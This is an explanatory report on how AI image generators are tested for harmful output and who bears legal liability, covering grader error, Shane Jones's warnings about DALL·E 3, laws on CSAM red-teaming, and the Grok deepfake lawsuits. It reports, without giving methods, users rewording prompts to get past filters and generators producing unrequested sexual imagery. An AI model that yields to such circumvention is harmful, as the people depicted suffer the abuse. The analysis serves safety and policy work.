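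A grader's errors are most misleading when the filter it evaluates makes the same ones. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 harmful pictures and the filter misses 50. The grader flags all 950 that the filter caught but only 10 of the 50 it missed, because both programs were trained on similar examples. The developer then counts 10 misses among 960 harmful pictures and reports a miss rate of about 1%, when the true rate is 5%. OpenAI's method for Images 2.0 is vulnerable to this problem because it tested the filters only on pictures that the grader had already labeled harmful.

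That grader judged each picture ten times and used the consensus as its verdict. This reduces the effect of random errors, but a grader that systematically applies a rule incorrectly is likely to repeat the error in most of the ten judgments.

A grader can also make a product look worse than it is. Out of 10,000 pictures shown to users, suppose 100 are harmful. The grader catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones. It reports 189 harmful pictures, and more than half of those are fine. When people have measured the grader's errors, a developer can correct for them:

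true rate = (reported rate − grader's false alarm rate) / (1 − grader's false alarm rate − grader's miss rate)

In the example this is (1.89% − 1%) / (1 − 1% − 10%), which gives the correct 1%. The measurement takes work because people have to label both the pictures the grader passed and those it flagged. If they check 300 passed pictures and find nothing harmful, up to 1% of the rest could still be harmful under the 3/n rule. Leng and colleagues reported how often older checkers agreed with people, but neither the Images 2.0 card nor the Images 2.5 card reports this for the grader.

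An overall agreement rate can also hide large differences between groups. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects CSAM, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The law makes such a classifier hard for outsiders to test. OpenAI trained and evaluated it through a partnership with NCMEC, using material from past cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that its main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The signal's miss rate for images of Black children was therefore two and a half to four times as high. A developer who used this classifier to grade an image generator would undercount the failures that harm Black children most.

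Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and note that other makers of such classifiers publish no cards, so nobody can tell whether theirs are better. OpenAI (2026) also reports offline and online evaluations of the classifier in separate sections of its card, but the cards for its image generators do not make this distinction.

Some harm is impossible for any grader, human or automatic, to detect. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people could use its generator to bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognize. A cartoon of a boy with a sandwich, for instance, may be a cruel joke at one school. OpenAI responded by letting people report abuse, which helps only if someone acts on the reports.

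### The warnings Microsoft received

In early December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in his own time when he found what he considered a way around its safeguards. Microsoft used the model in its free image tool, Designer. Jones told Microsoft, which directed him to OpenAI. On December 14, he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He took the letter down after Microsoft's legal department demanded it.

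About six weeks later, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. One post drew more than 45 million views in roughly 17 hours before X suspended the account. 404 Media traced the pictures to a group on the messaging service Telegram whose members used Designer and other tools. On January 30, 2024, Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general, citing the pictures as an example of the abuse that had worried him.

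Both companies disputed the warning. OpenAI said it had investigated the report as soon as it arrived and that the technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said the same of its own image tools. It also told 404 Media that it could not reproduce the explicit pictures and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters. It said it had strengthened its prompt filtering anyway, as a precaution. Users in the Telegram group found that their methods had stopped working.

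Nobody has shown that the Swift pictures depended on the weakness Jones reported, so fixing it might not have prevented them. But the companies framed the question narrowly, asking whether his technique defeated a filter. His larger claim was that the product delivered harmful pictures, which can happen even when every filter works as designed. OpenAI had its own evidence of this. Its 2023 card for DALL·E 3 reported that early versions sometimes produced sexual imagery nobody had requested, and the company had added an output classifier to deal with it.

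Jones kept testing, and on March 6, 2024, he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board about the same tool, by then called Copilot Designer. He said it still added sexualized women to pictures when the request didn't mention them, and readily drew violent scenes. For three months he had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating the app as suitable for everyone. He told CNBC that the team received more than 1,000 pieces of feedback a day and had only enough staff to pursue the worst problems.

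Within days, Microsoft blocked several of the requests he had named and began warning users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It said it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls. When CNBC repeated some of the tests, the tool refused the wording from its earlier report, but other requests still produced violent pictures. Blocking the reported wording stops the known examples from working, but testers can then no longer use those examples to check whether the underlying problem is gone.

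## How can anyone test for images that are illegal to make?

A developer can measure how often a generator produces gore by asking for it 3,000 times and counting the failures. In many countries, the same test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would be a crime, because every failure would create a new illegal image. Good intentions are often not a legal defense. Developers therefore have less direct evidence about this kind of failure than about any other, even though it is the most serious.

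Sexual images of adults are easier to test for, since the offense usually depends on a lack of consent. The Reuters reporters used photographs of themselves and one another, and AI Forensics used a picture of a woman who didn't exist. Neither approach works for CSAM. A child can't consent, and British law also covers abuse images of entirely invented children, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

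### The risk for testers in the United States

US federal law makes it a crime to possess or distribute CSAM. The definition includes altered pictures of an identifiable child and computer-generated pictures that look just like photographs of a real child. The law on invented children is more complicated. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on computer-generated CSAM, partly because it can be made without abusing a child. The following year Congress banned obscene pictures of children, whether or not the children exist. A tester can't know in advance which rule will apply, because the generator might reproduce a real face from its training data.

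Federal law offers a narrow defense to someone who has fewer than three illegal pictures and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities. That might help a tester who gets one picture by accident. But a generator that failed 1% of the time would produce about 30 illegal pictures in 3,000 requests, and a tester who showed even one to a colleague would lose the defense. The law also punishes attempts, so testing would carry some legal risk even if the generator refused every request.

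Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, analyzed this legal framework in a 2024 paper. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, she wrote in the *New York Times* that companies like xAI should test their models rigorously for illegal sexual content. But she argued that companies are afraid to run such tests because the law doesn't adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*).

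Prosecutors may have little interest in charging a company that tests its own product in good faith. But distributing CSAM carries a minimum sentence of five years, and few corporate lawyers would approve a test that relies on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges.

Outside researchers also risk breaking AI companies' terms of use, which often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who tries anyway may lose access or face legal action, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for outside evaluators. A company can agree not to enforce its own rules against them, but it can't exempt them from criminal law.

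Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for testers who keep to set conditions. The Justice Department set a partial precedent in 2022 when it adopted a policy of protecting "good-faith" cybersecurity researchers, according to Newser's summary of her article. A similar policy for CSAM testing would be quicker to introduce than a law, but a later administration could withdraw it and it wouldn't bind state prosecutors. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint*, from April 2026, asks states to keep their child exploitation laws fully enforceable against AI misuse while encouraging "rigorous and robust safety efforts by responsible providers".

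No federal bill of 2025 or 2026 seems to offer the protection Pfefferkorn describes. The closest is probably a 2025 proposal by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim to encourage developers to screen their training data for CSAM. According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, it combines a voluntary framework with limited protection from liability. That would help a developer who finds abuse images while cleaning a dataset, but not one who asks a finished model to make them. The Senate also passed the *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which would limit the liability of companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies, so senators are evidently willing to protect people who handle this material for a narrow and legitimate purpose.

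### Britain's plan for authorized testers

The British government announced a different solution on November 12, 2025. Under existing law, companies were "legally blocked" from testing for CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, Hanson (2025) told a fellow member of the House of Lords in *Crime and Policing Bill*. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down, pointed out that a tester could commit an offense by inadvertently creating such an image (IWF, 2025).

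Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a government minister make regulations that give authorized testers a defense for listed offenses they commit while checking whether a technology can create prohibited material, or was built or adapted to do so. An earlier version of the bill dealt only with tools for making CSAM. The final list of offenses also includes creating a fake intimate image of an adult.

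In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. The Home Office could also authorize its own staff or those of other departments, according to its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). AISI expects only a "small number" of organizations to qualify.

The regulations can attach conditions to each authorization and let the minister suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, and require testers to pay for the cost of running the system. Parliament has to approve the regulations, but not each tester. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to design safeguards that protect sensitive data, prevent illegal pictures from leaking and support the people who do the testing.

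The power came into force on June 29, 2026, two months after the Act became law. But it protects nobody until the minister makes regulations, which the Home Office had argued would allow a quicker response than an Act of Parliament when the technology changed. By early December, the government didn't seem to have made any regulations or authorized any testers. More than a year after the announcement, a British developer who tests directly for CSAM apparently runs the same legal risk as before.

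Under the British system, a minister vets each tester in advance, which makes it hard for an offender to pose as a researcher but also means that fewer people can look for problems. Someone like Shane Jones, who tested DALL·E 3 in his own time, would be unlikely to get an authorization. A safe harbor could cover anyone who met its conditions, but a court might have to decide afterward whether a particular person had met them. For CSAM, advance approval is probably better, because a leaked test image could itself harm a child whose likeness it shows. Advance approval would work best if the government authorized independent organizations as well as developers, because developers have a commercial interest in the results of their own tests.

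### Should testing be compulsory?

The main objection to the British law is that it allows testing without requiring it. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, wants testing to be mandatory, and Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports the same demand from other campaigners. The law gives companies a legal way to check their generators, but a careless company can ignore it and carry on as before. xAI rated sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk before the Grok surge, so it might not have applied for an authorization even if one had been available.

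In December 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a much broader law requiring independent tests of advanced AI models, warning that rules Britain adopted alone could restrict its access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His argument is weaker for CSAM, since leaving the British market over a test for child abuse images would embarrass a company. A more practical reason to wait is that, until authorized testers exist, a duty to test directly would require companies to break the criminal law.

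Even compulsory tests wouldn't prevent all misuse. AISI acknowledges this limit of checking models before release, particularly for open-weight models that offenders run on their own computers.

### What developers can test without making the images

AISI describes the methods that most companies use in the meantime as "indirect and imperfect". Many of these methods appear in Safety by Design, a set of child-safety principles from the US nonprofit Thorn. Companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI committed to the principles in April 2024. They promised to test throughout development whether their models could produce CSAM, but only as far as the law allows. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, the industry group Tech Coalition likewise advises testers to stay within the law while imitating real offenders' behavior, including in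 several languages.

Safer by Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) recommends that developers start by removing CSAM from their training data. They can search the data with hash matching and classifiers without generating any images. Senator Cornyn's office says many companies don't screen the material because the datasets are so large. If a search finds nothing, known abuse images are probably absent, but the model may still be able to combine what it learned from lawful pictures to produce new ones, as Thiel noted about LAION-5B.

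A tester can lawfully check, in separate tests, whether a generator can draw adult nudity and whether it can draw children in everyday scenes. If it can't draw nudity at all, it is unlikely to produce CSAM without further training. If it can do both, the developer has a reason to add safeguards but still doesn't know how often the model would combine the two.

A developer can use ordinary family photographs to measure how well a photo-editing system recognizes children. At the 97% detection rate of OpenAI's 2025 classifier, the age check would miss 300 out of 10,000 photographs of children, and other filters would have to stop those edits. But offenders may choose different photographs, and some may alter them first.

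Developers can also test each filter on its own. They can run a prompt filter with the generator disconnected, so no picture can result, and count how many harmful requests the filter lets through. An output filter is harder to test because the test requires real abuse images, which only a few organizations, such as OpenAI's partner NCMEC, may lawfully hold.

Testing the prompt filter and the output filter separately can't show how often both miss the same request. If the prompt filter misses 2% of requests for CSAM and the output filter misses 10% of abuse images, both filters could miss anywhere from zero to 2% of requests. A developer can't narrow that range much without generating the images.

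Official hash lists help even less with generated images, because a newly generated picture isn't on any list. They can show whether a system recognizes files that investigators have already identified, which is useful for checking uploads and training data. The British border force has a similar problem with new images when it scans phones and laptops for files in a police database of millions of known abuse images. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the scan will not detect newly created material that isn't yet in the database.

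### OpenAI's November 2026 measures

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its CSAM classifier free to vetted organizations, along with guidance for developers and support for investigators. It also began sharing warning signs of abuse with other platforms. ChatGPT now interrupts people who seem to be looking for abuse material, explains the consequences and points them toward help. OpenAI deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, and repeat offenders can lose their accounts or be reported to the authorities, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

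The classifier includes a signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated. OpenAI estimated that, on pictures users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, but this follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images in 52 flags instead of 100 raises the share of correct flags by a factor of 1.9.

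That helps the people who review the flags, since they see far fewer harmless pictures. But developers can learn little about the miss rate from the comparison, because it can't count abuse images that both tools missed. A result from fal, a company that tested the classifier early, has the same limit. Its reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM. A developer can use that figure to judge how far to trust a flag, but not to estimate how many abuse images the classifier missed.

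Another early tester, SafetyKit, reported that the classifier caught 90% of its cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. A developer could use that figure to judge an output filter for this kind of picture, but not to estimate how often a particular generator would make one.

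## Who is responsible for a harmful image: developer, platform or user?

Thorough testing costs money and strict filters drive customers away, so how much testing and filtering a company does depends partly on who is held responsible for the harmful images that get through. Lawmakers and courts in Europe and the United States are now deciding this, largely because of Grok, and they disagree about who should be responsible.

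### Three views of responsibility

In early January 2026, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On this view, the generator is a tool and the user is responsible for what it makes. The user picks the person to depict, knows whether she has agreed, and decides where the picture goes. Someone who types a forged letter in a word processor is a forger, and nobody blames the software company. If developers were liable for every misuse, they would refuse anything doubtful, including harmless requests from artists, doctors and others.

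xAI acted on this view in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making CSAM with Grok in breach of its terms of service. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) describes the case as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI says he engineered prompts to defeat its safeguards, and it wants damages and a permanent court order against him. The damages would go to xAI, not to the victims.

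The opposing view holds the company responsible because its model makes much of the image. Someone who forges a letter on a word processor writes every word, but a Grok user may supply only a photograph and a short instruction. The model generates the rest, including a body that was never photographed. On this view, the company is more like a photo studio that retouches pictures to order than the maker of a word processor. If a studio altered a photo to undress a customer's colleague at the customer's request, it could hardly claim that the customer had made the picture.

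The developer can also foresee the misuse, as xAI did in its own privacy assessment. And it can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else, because one filter stops pictures that thousands of victims would otherwise have to find and report themselves. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place liability on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. The US judge Learned Hand had put a related idea into a formula in 1947. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution when:

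burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a filter on photo edits costs $1 million a year to run and wrongly refuses harmless edits worth another $1 million to users. If it prevents 2,000 non-consensual intimate images a year, each of which would do $5,000 of harm, it avoids $10 million of harm for $2 million, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. A further measure that costs $20 million and stops 100 more images avoids $500,000 of harm, so by the same comparison the developer isn't obliged to add it. The dollar value placed on humiliation is debatable, but on this reasoning a developer's duty is strongest where the failure is easiest to prevent.

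A third view divides responsibility by control and knowledge. The user controls the request and knows whether the person depicted has consented. The developer controls the model and its filters, and can see patterns across millions of requests. The platform controls how far a picture spreads and learns about it when someone complains. Each is responsible for what it could have prevented and what it knew or should have known. Without the "should have known" standard, a company could reduce its responsibility by not looking for harm. xAI, for example, had no reliable count of the harmful pictures its standalone service had made.

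Holding one party more responsible for a harmful image doesn't make the others less responsible, even if each tries to blame the others. For example, a court can send the user to prison and still order the company to pay the victim.

### How the views handle three cases

A man uploads a colleague's photograph to an image generator, explicitly asks for a nude version and gets it. He is clearly to blame, as the first view holds, but that view gives no good reason to excuse the developer. The purpose was clear from the request, and competing products refused every comparable request in the Reuters test. The man and the developer both had control and knowledge, so each is fully responsible. If he posts the picture on an unconnected social network, that network has done little wrong unless it learns of the picture and leaves it up. X had less excuse in January because it had built the generator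 into conversations on its own platform.

In the second case, the man is refused 40 times and succeeds on the 41st attempt. The developer did try to stop him, and his persistence leaves no doubt about his intent. Holding the developer liable for every bypass, however ingenious, would work more like insurance than blame. It might still be a fair way to compensate victims, because a company can spread the cost over all its customers.

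However, a company that runs its own service can also see when a user keeps retrying. If it has refused forty requests involving the same photograph, it has good evidence of what the user intends with the next one. The company's responsibility therefore depends on whether it limited attempts, whether the weakness was already known, and how quickly it acted on reports. One complaint against xAI alleges that a man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single childhood photograph of his stepdaughter. According to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, the complaint also alleges that xAI sent only one report about her to NCMEC and did not attach the images. If that is accurate, xAI can't blame the failure solely on the user's ingenuity.

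Responsibility is hardest to assign when someone alters an open-weight model. Suppose a developer keeps nudity out of its training data and publishes the weights. A stranger retrains the model to generate nudity and uploads it to a hosting site, and a third person runs it at home. The developer's last decision was to publish, so it should be judged on what it tested, what it left in the data and how easily it expected others to undo the safeguard. The stranger and the final user deserve most of the blame, and the hosting site controls how easily people find the file.

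This reasoning doesn't help a developer whose model undresses people in images without modification, as most of the models AI Forensics tested did. Even when the division of blame is clear, it may not help the victim, because the people most at fault are often anonymous and unable to pay damages.

### The EU ban on generators of intimate images

EU law now comes close to the third view. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, and they took effect on December 2, 2026. Point (ba) covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and point (bb) covers CSAM.

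The law sets different tests for a provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and a deployer, which uses one under its own authority. A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose, as it is for a nudifying app. A provider with no such purpose also breaks it if both of these are true:

- The system's design, training, abilities or features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
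- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

So a model is legal if its safeguards are good enough or if it couldn't produce the material even without them. "Reproducible" probably excludes a single result that nobody can repeat.

The regulation's recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, list data cleaning, training a model to refuse, prompt and output filters, usage limits, abuse detection and a way to report images as safeguards. Under the recitals, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of prohibited output. A company can't meet that standard just by describing its filters, which is what X Corp. and xAI did in Canada.

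The binding text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while under the recitals a sufficient reduction is enough, and neither gives a number. OpenAI's Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 0.52% of hostile sexual prompts, a category broader than pictures of real people. A regulator might call that rate the state of the art, but might also point out that someone who made 200 independent attempts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe picture.

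Providers must also account for foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant technical modification. Rewording a refused request requires none, so blaming "adversarial users" would be a weak defense in the EU. Retraining a model probably counts as significant, which would protect the original developer in the third case. The person who retrained the model to undress people and published it would probably become a provider, with a purpose the law forbids. The law's treatment of a ready-made LoRA file is less clear, because creating the file takes technical work but anyone else can add it to a model in a few clicks.

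#### What falls outside the ban

The new EU ban on intimate images covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and sexually explicit activity. Its recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts don't show. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini is therefore outside the ban, and so is much of what the @Grok account posted in January. The full nudity that AI Forensics obtained from Grok's website would be covered. Canada's privacy law went further than the EU ban because its test is whether the company had consent to use the person's image, however much skin the picture shows.

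Lawmakers drew the narrower line to keep clothing try-on apps and medical illustrations legal and to justify the restriction on free expression. They also exempted edits that don't change how much of the body is exposed, such as brightening an existing intimate picture. A provider that openly sells a generator for intimate images must include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

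A deployer breaks the ban only by deliberately using a system to make the prohibited material, so accidental output and lawful use of a badly protected generator don't count. The AI Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they act for purely personal, non-professional reasons. A student who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate will therefore usually fall under national criminal law instead. A 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce such pictures and spread them publicly, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

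The law gives testers some protection. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that the CSAM ban doesn't apply where national law recognizes a "without right" defense, which countries can offer for medical, scientific or similar purposes. The recitals list red teaming to check compliance as a legitimate use, but testers still need the country where they run the test to recognize that defense.

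#### Fines and enforcement

Under the AI Act, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A nudifying app with €1 million in turnover would risk at most €70,000, so an order to leave the market may worry its owner more than the fine. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) also says that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

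National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. The office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both the system and the model, so it would probably supervise all of Grok's services. Britain's Ofcom, by contrast, found that it could investigate X but not xAI.

On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifying apps off their services. It used the Digital Services Act because the new prohibitions bind providers and deployers but not the companies that help people find a tool. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that the prohibitions leave out too many of those involved. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including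 46 women, to deepfake pornography. That figure includes dead links and removed sites, and only eight members, all women, had manipulated pictures online at the time. But another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, whose owners may never use an image generator themselves but put a link to a nudifying app next to a politician's portrait or biography.

Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to have a duty to check whom they serve. They also want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. A payment company can't inspect pictures, but it can stop serving a known nudifying app at little cost. The argument from control therefore supports at least a narrow duty.

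The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply and will take comments until January 8, 2027. Such guidelines don't bind courts, but companies and regulators will rely on them until judges rule. They would help most if they explained what evidence makes a safeguard "adequate" and when a modification becomes "significant".

### How Britain and the United States divide it

Britain relies more on criminal law. Sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 now make it an offense to make or supply a "purported intimate image generator". The Home Office's October 2026 guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, calls these nudification tools. A general-purpose generator is probably outside the offenses unless prosecutors can show that someone made or adapted it to create intimate images of this kind. British law also punishes users.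 Sharing a fake intimate image without consent was already a crime, and since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one or ask someone else to. The British definition of an intimate image includes a person wearing only underwear, so it is wider than the EU's, though it may still exclude a person in a bikini.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, concentrates on publication. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic fake, or to threaten to do so. Publishing carries up to two years in prison if the image shows an adult and up to three if it shows a child. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal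 Trade Commission enforces this duty.

The act doesn't apply to a picture that its maker never shares, and it doesn't require developers to build safeguards. It also defines intimate images by nudity and explicit conduct, so it doesn't cover most bikini edits. It gives the classmate a right to have the picture removed once she has found it. Shultz and colleagues note that Britain has also adopted a 48-hour limit, while the EU still has no fixed deadline. A deadline limits how far a picture spreads, but many people can see it in two days.

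Minnesota has gone further than Congress by banning nudifying tools, and xAI sued to block the law. Federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on September 4, 2026, even though the Justice Department had sided with the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The refusal doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which has no sympathy for nudifying apps, objects that the law isn't narrow enough. A broad ban may lead developers to disable harmless photo edits to be safe, which would have the same effect as an overly strict filter.

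| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Providers and deployers | Supplying a generator of intimate images or CSAM, or using one for that purpose | Bikini pictures; private users |
| British offenses | Makers and suppliers of nudification tools; users | Making or supplying the tool; creating or sharing the picture | Probably most general-purpose generators |
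| Take It Down Act | Publishers and platforms | Publishing the picture, or failing to remove it in 48 hours | Making the picture; the generator |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Compensation for injury from a defective product | Humiliation without a medically recognized injury |

### When is an image generator defective?

Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer, often without proving that it was careless. The new EU Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its reasonably foreseeable use.

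Three of its rules could help someone whose picture a generator has altered. First, the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party, such as the user, also contributed to the damage. Second, the court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A victim might therefore be able to use a breach of the AI Act's ban as evidence, though no court has yet decided whether the ban counts as such a rule. Third, the court presumes a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, so test results that a system card omits could become important.

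But the directive mainly compensates death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and damage to property or data. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. If strangers pass around a fake nude picture of a woman, she could claim for a diagnosed anxiety disorder that results, but she would need a different law to claim for humiliation alone. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects a hobbyist who releases an altered model but not necessarily a company that publishes weights to promote its business.

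US law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's design, such as a missing bolt in a car. A design defect affects every copy, because the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A marketing defect is a failure to warn or instruct properly. If an image generator routinely grants harmful requests, the natural claim is that its design is defective.

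Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk without making the product too expensive or much less useful. This test is close to Hand's formula, and plaintiffs can use competitors' products as evidence. When NPR tested chatbots in July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's refused to put a woman in a bikini. A jury could reasonably conclude from this that a safer design was available. xAI could answer that its rivals' products also refuse many harmless edits, so their false alarm rates would become evidence.

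Courts first have to accept that a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about a chatbot rather than an image generator, a federal court in Florida rejected the argument that software can never be a product. The court only allowed the claim to proceed and did not find the chatbot defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as part of a wider move toward judging digital services by their design.

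### The lawsuits over Grok

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on January 15, 2026. She says Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, into sexual images that then spread on X. She also says xAI failed to remove them after she asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that her claims include all three kinds of product defect, negligence and unjust enrichment.

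The case quickly moved to federal court, and much of the dispute so far has been over where it should be heard. xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms of service by suing in New York. In April she asked the Texas court to dismiss that suit as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's case page, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026). By August, xAI was asking the court to let the suit proceed (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). Neither court seems to have ruled on whether Grok was defective.

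Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in a California federal court in March. Their case tests whether a developer is responsible for harmful images made through another company's app. The person who made sexual images of them used neither Grok nor X, but they say he used an app that relied on xAI's model, according to WPLN's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. If so, xAI had no direct relationship with him, but it controlled which companies could use its model and on what terms.

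In July, two more plaintiffs joined the case, including the woman in Wyoming whose stepfather allegedly made the 7,000 images and videos. The plaintiffs also added Stability AI as a defendant, alleging that the app in the Tennessee case relied on its image tools. The app may have used both companies' models, but the plaintiffs will probably have to show which one produced the pictures. They accuse the companies of producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking, acting negligently, designing a defective product and creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. They want compensation and better safeguards.

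The claim against Stability AI resembles the third test case, except that the plaintiffs can point to a safer design the company actually released, the strictly filtered Stable Diffusion 2. WHYY cites research in which a later version produced more sexual content. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Annika Martin, says the company relaxed its safeguards for profit after users rejected the safer model. Stability AI didn't respond to a request for comment. The company could cite the loss of quality caused by the strict filter in its defense, and a court would then have to decide how much of that loss a reasonable developer should accept.

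Another proposed class action, in San José, shows why terms of service are a poor way to settle what a company owes people who never accepted them, even if courts enforce them against users. Four people accuse xAI of defective design, negligence, defamation and appropriating their likeness, among other claims, in a case described in Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* and KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. xAI wanted to move the case to Texas because the three who use X had clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms. The fourth, who is not alleged to be an X user, says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. The judge refused to pause or transfer the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

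The British Labour MP Jess Asato filed a High Court claim against xAI on June 3. She says that in January users had Grok make an explicit video of her and pictures of her in a bikini. The Next Web's *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (2026) calls the case the first high-profile British test of whether an AI developer is directly liable for what its tool generates. Asato relies on data protection law and misuse of private information, so she doesn't have to prove a defect, and the bikini pictures may count even though they show no nudity. She wants damages, an acknowledgment that the treatment was unlawful and an order that xAI comply with British law. The claim was still pending in mid-July, and no judgment seems to have followed.

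Virginia and Oregon took a different approach on November 23, alleging that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safety while promoting its "spicy mode", according to The Next Web's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* refers to "false reassurances" to millions of Virginians with X accounts. Virginia also alleges in its complaint that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", as quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). This is still an allegation, but if the states can prove that executives chose weak safeguards to attract users, the comparison with a neutral tool largely fails.

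### Does Section 230 protect a company from its own model's pictures?

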